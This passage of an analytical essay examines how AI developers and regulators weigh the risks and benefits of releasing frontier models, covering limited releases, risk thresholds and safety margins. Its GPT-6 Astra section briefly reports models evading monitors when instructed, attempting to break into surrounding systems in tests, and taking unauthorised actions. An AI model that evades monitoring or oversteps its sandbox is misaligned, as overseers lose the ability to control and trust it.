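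The draws behind the 80% to 95% range varied only the success rates of the old and new models. The loss from delay, the damage from an attack and the speed at which users install patches stayed fixed, so the range is not the probability that early access is the right policy. Someone who thinks a week's delay causes ten times the assumed loss disagrees about the payoffs, which none of the draws varied. For Mythos Preview, some head start remained best at every value the researchers examined for the loss from delay, but the best length changed with that value.

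The payoff also omits misuse outside cybersecurity, and it counts the model's other uses, from writing software to studying diseases, only through c. It treats everyone with software to protect as a single defender, so it can't reflect any unfairness in who gets early access. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that the developer's own cost of delay may lead it to choose a shorter head start than would be best for society.

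### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's real decision was more complicated. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it would give Mythos Preview to a group of large companies and software organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, for defensive work. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, and wanted defenders to fix what flaws they could first.

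This resembles the early access in *The Oracle's Gambit*, but Anthropic set no date for giving everyone the same model. It said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to release models of that class once it had better safeguards. It did so nine weeks later with Fable 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. But it passes risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

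Anthropic had therefore separated the model's general benefits from its most dangerous abilities, which was not an option in the game. The public got most of the benefits after nine weeks, while access to the strongest hacking abilities was still restricted after 24 weeks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a later model of the same class is also available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic told Axios that the safeguards would also divert some legitimate security and scientific work.

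There is some evidence of how the limited release affected security. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studies firms that had early access, using Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude from its models, as a comparison group. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and took no longer to fix them. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch.

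But the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change, so the lower share largely reflects the larger number of disclosures. Mosk could see when firms issued fixes but not when users installed them. Anthropic chose the firms, which were already among the world's largest software producers, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment.

Even with perfect evidence, people could disagree about whether this was a good way to limit the release. Independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws, had no access to the model. Those who had worked only on the selected firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. This shift may have helped some of the people the limited release left out. But an evaluator who gives users of Chinese software equal weight may still judge the release differently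 from one who cares mainly about American security.

### Varying the values too

*The Oracle's Gambit* favours early access partly because much of its payoff is fixed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) varies more of the assumptions and compares four policies: a developer can keep control of access, give selected defenders the model before publishing its weights, publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions.

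In this model, withholding delays only people who can't get a similar AI system elsewhere. If well-funded attackers can quickly steal or build one, withholding may mainly delay small organisations trying to defend themselves. Publication is still not necessarily the better policy, because it also enables less skilled attackers, and nobody can recall the weights.

Commey computed the best policy for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Some inputs were factual, such as how quickly attackers find substitutes, and others partly reflected values, such as the benefits of open access and the loss from being unable to recall a model. Each of the four policies was best for some combinations: publishing with safeguards for 43.6%, early access for defenders for 31.3%, controlled access for 18.3% and minimal restrictions for 6.8%.

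These percentages are not probabilities, as Commey points out, and they depend heavily on the input ranges the analyst picks. Controlled access won 7.7% of the combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. Its share also fell from 31.5% when the weight on the benefits of openness was in the lowest quarter of its range to 6.5% when that weight was in the highest quarter.

Some of the calculation can still help people with different values. For early access to work, defenders must put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of d per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of s per year, and the head start lasts t years, the chance of this is:

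d/(d + s) × (1 − e^(−(d + s)t))

With Commey's illustrative rates, d = 2.5 and s = 0.95, a 24-week head start succeeds about 58% of the time and a nine-week head start about 33%. People with different values could work together on better estimates of d and s, but they would still have to decide whether a 58% chance of success is worth the wait.

### A lottery that everyone accepts

Another approach is to ask each party only whether a proposal is good enough. In Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, each party has a minimum standard, and the aim is to find a random mixture of options that meets all of them. Their example has three parties and three ways to deploy an AI system:

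| Party | Utility of option 1 | Utility of option 2 | Utility of option 3 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Each option alone falls below someone's minimum. But a lottery with a 25% chance of option 1, a 60% chance of option 2 and a 15% chance of option 3 gives A an expected utility of 0.64, B 0.725 and C 0.32, so all three accept it.

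Nobody has to reveal these numbers. An algorithm proposes a lottery, and each party answers yes or no. If a party refuses, the algorithm tests other lotteries on that party until the answers show which ones it would accept, then proposes a new lottery that fits all the answers so far. The algorithm never compares one party's utilities with another's, so it avoids the problem of scales.

Sometimes no acceptable lottery exists. For example, if two parties each insist on at least a 60% chance of a different option, no lottery can satisfy both. The algorithm can prove this from their answers. Choo and colleagues suggest that the developer should then look for new options, such as extra safeguards, instead of searching further for a compromise.

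The lottery is awkward for a decision about releasing a model because, if the developer draws once and acts on the result, it will choose an option that one of the parties would have rejected if it had been offered alone. For the lottery to work, the parties have to care about their chances before the draw and accept the result afterwards.

Choo and colleagues suggest that a developer could also mix options by sending some requests to a capable but riskier model and others to a safer one. This avoids relying on a single random draw, but the risk may not be split in the same proportions as the requests. If 10% of requests reach the riskier model, an attacker who sends the same request 20 times has about an 88% chance of reaching it at least once.

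The parties' minimum standards are value judgements too, and somebody has to choose the parties. A lottery that satisfies A, B and C may be unacceptable to a fourth party whom nobody consulted. The ranges in a sensitivity analysis also depend on whose values are included. The evaluators with L = 1,000 and L = 3,500 could agree on a limited release, but one who also counts future people and sets L at 1.5 million would withhold the model. A developer can make agreement easier to reach by leaving that evaluator out, but the agreement will then cover only the people the developer included.

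## What values are built into the rules that developers and regulators use?

Developers usually decide whether to release a model by following written rules, and before anyone has tested the model, the people who write those rules decide how much risk to accept. The rules rarely include utilities. An outsider can sometimes work out the value of L that would justify a rule, but it is easy to get wrong.

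### Limits on risk and limits on ability

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that somebody will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In UK nuclear power, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 a year for each plant and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

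AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are stated model abilities that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry when it can give a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Testers can measure what a model does much more reliably than they can estimate how often someone will use it to cause a disaster. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, but use risk thresholds to help set them.

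A capability threshold doesn't determine how strong the safeguards should be unless it comes with a limit on risk. In the release example, a model with the dangerous capability has a 5% chance of leading to disaster. Two developers could publish the same capability threshold but accept different levels of risk. One who will accept a 1% chance of disaster needs safeguards that remove 80% of the risk, while one who will accept 1 in 10,000 needs safeguards that remove 99.8%.

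*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also argues that current capability thresholds mostly capture whether a harm is possible and often neglect the circumstances that make it likely, such as who is trying to attack whom. Developers then find it hard to justify any particular level of protection because they have not tied it to a particular harm.

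### Reading a limit backwards

The break-even probability is 1/(1 + L). If a developer sets its limit at the break-even probability, anyone can recover L from the limit:

L = 1/limit − 1

| Limit | What it applies to | L, if the limit is a break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | one model release | 99 |
| 0.01% | one model release | 9,999 |
| 1 in 10,000 | a year of one UK nuclear plant (unacceptable above) | 9,999 |
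| 1 in a million | a year of one UK nuclear plant (broadly acceptable below) | 999,999 |
| 1 in a billion | one flight-hour | 999,999,999 |

A developer who would release a model at a 0.9% chance of disaster and withhold it at 1.1% treats the disaster as about 99 times as bad as a harmless release is good. Working out this ratio is useful because the developer may never have considered it and may not agree with it.

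The nuclear figures show that the calculation doesn't always work. Both limits concern the same death, which can't be both 9,999 and 999,999 times as bad as the benefit is good. In industries with two limits, operators whose risk falls between them commonly have to keep reducing it until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Neither limit marks the point at which benefit and harm balance.

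Aviation gives an even stranger result. If a plane carries 200 people who each value an hour of flying at $50, an hour's flight is worth $10,000, and an L of about a billion puts the loss from a crash at $10 trillion. At the US Department of Transportation's rate of $14.2 million per life, 200 deaths come to about $2.8 billion. The aviation limit therefore implies a value for each passenger's life of about 3,500 times the official rate. A much more likely explanation for the limit is that manufacturers can build planes this safe at a price passengers will pay, so nobody has had to ask what risk would be worth taking if they couldn't.

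### Strict limits without a large L

Koessler and colleagues describe three trade-offs that anyone setting a risk threshold has to settle: how to weigh the possible harms against the benefits, how far to take into account the money, time and effort needed to reduce the risk, and how cautious to be, given that all of these quantities are uncertain. The break-even formula deals only with harms and benefits.

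The right limit on risk can depend heavily on how much benefit is given up to reduce that risk. In the release example, delaying a few months to add safeguards gives up a tenth of the benefit and leaves a 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster. An evaluator with L = 100 who can only release now or withhold should release if p is below about 1%. If he can also delay, he should do so if p is above about 0.1%. If delaying gave up only a hundredth of the benefit, he should delay if p is above about 0.015%. A reader who mistook these limits for break-even probabilities would infer L values of about 100, 960 and 6,700, although the evaluator's values were the same each time.

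Some regulators set disproportionately strict limits on large accidents. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the limit for an accident that kills ten people is 1 in 100,000 a year, and it becomes 100 times stricter each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. The limit for an accident that kills 1,000 people is therefore 1 in a billion a year. It would be 1 in 10 million if regulators cared only about the expected number of deaths. The stricter limit reflects a judgement about how bad it is for many people to die together, and people who value every life equally could reasonably disagree with that judgement.

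Google's 2018 AI principles said that where there was a material risk of harm, the company would proceed only if it believed that the benefits "substantially" outweighed the risks. The word "substantially" builds in caution. If it means that the expected benefit must be at least three times the expected harm, a company with L = 100 should accept a risk of up to about 0.33%. An outsider who saw that limit and assumed that the benefit only had to exceed the harm would wrongly conclude that the company's L was 300.

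Many limits are also not based on any calculation. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and that few have systematically compared costs and benefits. In a survey they cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million (a British limit for transporting dangerous substances) to 1 in 100 billion (a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels). This difference is not evidence that the Swiss value a life 100,000 times as much as the British do.

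The apparent L also depends on how a regulator divides up the risk. The US space industry used to have separate limits for explosive debris, toxic release and blast during a rocket launch, each set at 30 in a million. It later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which allowed about the same total risk. Inferring L from these limits gives about 33,000 for each separate limit and 9,999 for the combined one.

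Maritime regulators are one exception to the copying. They estimated how much benefit society needs in return for each death it risks, using a ratio from aviation and measuring benefits by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that this would work badly for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. If a developer's revenue is only a tenth of the total benefit, and the harm is counted in full, L would be ten times too high.

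### Which harms are severe enough?

OpenAI uses two definitions of severe harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets the level at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its obligations under Californian and European rules, includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. When it published the governance framework in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks.

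A cyberattack that killed 500 people would therefore meet the definition in one document but not the other. OpenAI says its other safety measures cover many harms below the higher threshold. But if an analyst used the higher threshold to draw a decision tree with only two branches, the attack would end up on the harmless branch.

Both definitions pair a number of deaths with a sum of money, which implies a dollar value per death. One pairs 50 deaths with $1 billion, or $20 million per death, not far above the official $14.2 million. The other implies $100 million per death if "thousands" means 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion. These may just be round numbers that seemed suitably large, but an analyst who used them as cut-offs would, on this reading, give deaths more weight relative to money under the second definition.

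Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also has five conditions for tracking a danger, which it says Meta's framework partly inspired. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring the danger to be measurable is practical, but it excludes dangers that nobody has found a way to test for. Requiring the harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy favours sudden harms over gradual ones. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework because it didn't meet the conditions, and said it would handle the risk through its other policies. Harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference, reappears in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, though the company describes its approach to it as exploratory.

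Rules about which harms a model causes can also leave people out. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold might cover only harms that result directly from developing or using a model. Such a threshold would count the victims of an attack but not workers who lose their jobs to AI. They also suggest that looking 12 months ahead might suit a company's business cycle, but note that a biological weapon can take several years to develop.

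### Where the benefits come in

OpenAI's advisers decide whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm by looking at the model's capabilities, the ways it could cause the harm, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the baseline risk from other companies' models. This list omits the benefits of releasing the model. But no safeguard is perfect, so the advisers have to decide how much remaining risk is small enough, and they probably need some idea of what the release is worth to do this. OpenAI also asks them to recommend measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

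Other developers mention benefits more openly. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Meta assesses both risks and benefits under its 2025 framework, and Anthropic weighs the two when it sets deployment standards under its policy of the same year. The companies also differ in what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Meta treats some thresholds as tripwires and responds by stopping development or not releasing the model. Anthropic and OpenAI must usually add safeguards before they go further. A tripwire makes sense if no safeguard would be good enough, or if the developer wants to avoid arguing about safeguards when a valuable model is ready.

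Google DeepMind and Anthropic have begun to use safety cases for particular risks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It can show that a risk is below some level, but someone still has to choose that level.

Ziosi and colleagues doubt that cost-benefit analysis suits these decisions, because uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to quantify. They list which other method to use as an open problem. A rule that leaves out benefits avoids having to estimate them, but a developer following it would make the same decision about a model that cures a disease and an equally risky one that writes slightly better advertisements.

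### Compared with whose models?

Many developers judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what would exist without it. Koessler and colleagues think this is usually sensible for existing dangers such as cyberattacks, as long as the increase is measured in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But the marginal risk depends on the baseline, and developers have compared their models with human performance, the world at an earlier date, their own previous model and their competitors' models.

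Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases in risk that are each acceptable add up to a large one, and say that the industry has no shared baseline to prevent it. For example, a rule might allow each release to add up to 0.1 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If 20 companies release models in turn, and each adds 0.05 points to the risk that existed just before, all 20 pass, but the chance of disaster rises by a full percentage point. If every company had measured the increase from the same starting date, the third release would have broken the limit.

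When AI developers compare a new model with the most dangerous one already available, the baseline gets looser as more dangerous models are released. European transport instead requires a new system to bring no more risk than the best existing ones, so its baseline gets stricter as transport gets safer.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor. Semafor also reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Its policy therefore now depends on what other companies are doing as well as on its own safeguards.

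A developer could defend such a change without caring any less about a disaster. Suppose that continuing brings a 2% chance of disaster, but that if this developer pauses, a rival will continue and the chance will still be 1.9%. With L = 99, the break-even probability is 1%, so the developer should pause if it compares continuing with a world in which nobody continues. If it takes the rival's behaviour as given, continuing adds only 0.1 percentage points to the risk, so it should continue. If the rival were more careless, pausing could even increase the risk.

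But the rival can use the same argument. Each company adds only 0.1 points as long as the other continues, but if both paused, the whole 2% would disappear. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. The choice of baseline is also a moral one. Someone who thinks a company is responsible for the danger it creates, whatever others would have done, will count the full 2%.

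Under its own rules, OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also say publicly that it has done so and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

The conditions are better than none, especially the one about telling the public. But having stronger safeguards than a rival is a weak requirement if the rival has hardly any. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the condition about overall risk, and its strength depends on what OpenAI considers a meaningful increase.

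### Safety margins in the European code

Developers who follow the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable and include a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin should allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after testing, that tests don't bring out its full abilities, or that people get around its safeguards. Developers must also give their reasons for releasing the model.

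The Code allows developers to express risk as a score such as "moderate", as a combination such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or as a range of probabilities and losses in euros. Its numerical example uses the letters X and Y in place of figures, so it shows the format without suggesting any figures. By contrast, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents itself.

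The size of the margin can decide whether a model is released. Suppose a developer's limit is 1% and its best estimate of the risk is 0.4%. If it doubles the estimate to be safe, it gets 0.8% and can release the model. If it triples the estimate, it gets 1.2% and can't. The margin effectively lowers the limit to 0.5% or 0.33%, so the apparent L is 199 or 299. That difference may reflect both a judgement about how far wrong the tests could be and a judgement about which mistake would be worse.

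OpenAI says it includes appropriate safety margins, such as precautionary classifications, when deciding whether to accept a risk. It does not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but its framework does not give those levels as probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks often lack the safety margins that the regulatory documents call for.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the limits, because they have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies that impose risks on other people. This seems right, but a regulator would face the same trade-offs. Experience in industries that already have official limits also shows how easily a regulator could copy a number from somewhere else.

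### Adding up separate risks

A model can pass a separate test for each danger and still be too risky overall. Suppose a developer limits the chance of a biological attack, a cyberattack and loss of control to 0.5% each, and a new model has a 0.4% chance of causing each. The model passes all three tests, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 1.2%. For an evaluator with L = 100, the break-even probability is about 1%, so the model should not be released.

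Ziosi and colleagues say that developers' frameworks mostly treat each risk separately, and that the rules for combining risks are often missing or implicit. Adding probabilities is fairly simple if the disasters are equally bad and independent, but the dangers of AI include deaths, financial losses, discrimination and a gradual loss of trust. To combine these, a developer needs to weight each kind of harm, as analysts weight separate objectives, and people will disagree about the weights.

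One established principle would allow a new risk if the same system reduces other risks by at least as much. A developer could then argue that a model's help with medicine makes up for its help with cyberattacks. This treats the people the model saves and the people it harms as interchangeable. The opposite approach blocks the release if any single risk is unacceptable, however much the model reduces other risks. This protects each group, but it sometimes blocks a model that would have made people safer on average.

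### Declaring the loss before the test

If nobody has stated L before the tests, a developer can choose it afterwards to suit the result. Suppose the tests put p at 0.5%. An L of 150 gives a break-even probability of 0.66% and allows the release, while an L of 300 gives 0.33% and forbids it. Both values might have seemed reasonable before the tests, but a developer with a finished model and waiting customers has a strong reason to favour 150.

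Koessler and colleagues see preventing this kind of motivated reasoning as one of the main benefits of setting risk thresholds in advance. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to changes in AI systems that act for a company. Before making a change, the company would have to declare what counts as a loss and how it will decide.

Besides L, a useful declaration for a model release would specify which outcomes, people and period count, and what situation the release is compared with. Otherwise, the developer could change any of these later and get a different answer from the same L. Giving a range for L would often be more honest than giving a single value. The developer could say that it will release the model if releasing it is the best option for every L between 100 and 1,000, and otherwise ask an outside panel.

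Fixing L also gives anyone who wants the release a reason to press for a lower estimate of p. If L is set at 300, they need the testers to report a risk below 0.33%. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest using more assessors, including outsiders, or having each assessor estimate only one step. For a biological weapon, the steps could be having the idea, acquiring the material, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it.

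Splitting up the work helps only if the assessors aren't all biased in the same direction. If five people each understate their probability by a fifth, the product of the five falls by about two thirds, and a true risk of 0.5% is reported as 0.16%. It would be safer to choose at least some assessors who gain nothing from the release.

It should be possible to change a declaration, because testing may reveal a kind of harm that nobody had listed, and the developer then has to put a value on it after seeing some results. As a precaution, the developer could ask for that value from people who know what the harm is but not how likely it appeared in the tests, just as pathologists examine slides without knowing which animals received the chemical.

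For its automated tests, OpenAI sets in advance the score that would suggest a model has reached a capability threshold. It then makes the final decision about the threshold through a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. This lets the company correct for a bad test, but it also leaves room to explain away an inconvenient score. In its framework, OpenAI does not ask staff to quantify the loss from a disaster or the benefit of a release, though an advance declaration would most need to include these.

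### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI offered the model widely but at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It planned to extend this access to more defenders. On 5 November, OpenAI's *Safety* page listed a separate cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber.

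OpenAI named two ways in which Astra could cause severe harm. A malicious user could use it to attack important systems, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The second danger was a current concern, and in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra had added urgency to its work on safeguards.

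The main benefit OpenAI named for Astra's cybersecurity skills was to defenders. Before the release, it said such models should help them find and fix flaws before attackers do. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledged its restrictions would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to protect themselves. The extra checks could also interrupt tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead from the new monitoring at about 20% of computing.

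OpenAI published a good deal of evidence about the safeguards. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted the models to break into the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, Sol tried to break in 56% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

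OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. That may well be a good trade between two kinds of safety, but OpenAI did not say how it had compared them.

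OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Neither *Path to Astra* nor the *Safety overview* gives a probability of disaster, a size for the loss or a figure for the benefit. To estimate the probability of disaster from a refusal rate, an analyst would also need to know how many people will try to misuse the model, how skilled they are, how often the other safeguards will stop them and how much damage they will do if they succeed.

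The decision is very weak evidence of OpenAI's values. Let p be the chance that a full release causes a disaster, and L the harm of that disaster as a multiple of the full release's benefit. Suppose that the restricted release kept 90% of the benefit and carried a tenth of the risk. It would then be better than a full release if p × L was above about 0.11, and better than withholding the model if p × L was below about 9. With p at 0.001, this allows any L between about 110 and 9,000. The 90% and the tenth are guesses, and different guesses would give a different range. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI was weighing benefits and harms to everyone, but it also had its own revenue and reputation to consider.

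### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, later the same month. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI said it did this to meet its safety standards and accepted slower releases as a result.

The stated harm is a model that takes unauthorized actions, and the stated drawback is delay. Outsiders can only guess how often the model took such actions, how bad the results might have been and how much users lost by waiting, all of which a decision analysis would have to include.

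OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show that it thought GPT-6.1 Astra was much more dangerous, because the two decisions had different alternatives. Without GPT-6 Astra, users would have had to keep using GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas without GPT-6.1 Astra they still had GPT-6 Astra and, about seven weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Suppose that a year's use of GPT-6 Astra has a value of 1, that a disaster has a value of −100, and that GPT-6.1 Astra would have been 10% more useful than GPT-6 Astra for the seven weeks. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would then have added about 0.013 to the benefit, so the break-even probability of disaster would have been about 1 in 7,400. For GPT-6 Astra, the break-even probability would have been about 1 in 100 if the alternative was to have no model for a year. A developer with the same values in both cases should therefore accept a risk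 more than 70 times higher for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-6.1 Astra.

This assumes that OpenAI expected to have a replacement soon, which it may not have known in September. It also assumes that an unreleased model is harmless inside the company, and the Hugging Face incident is a good reason to doubt that.
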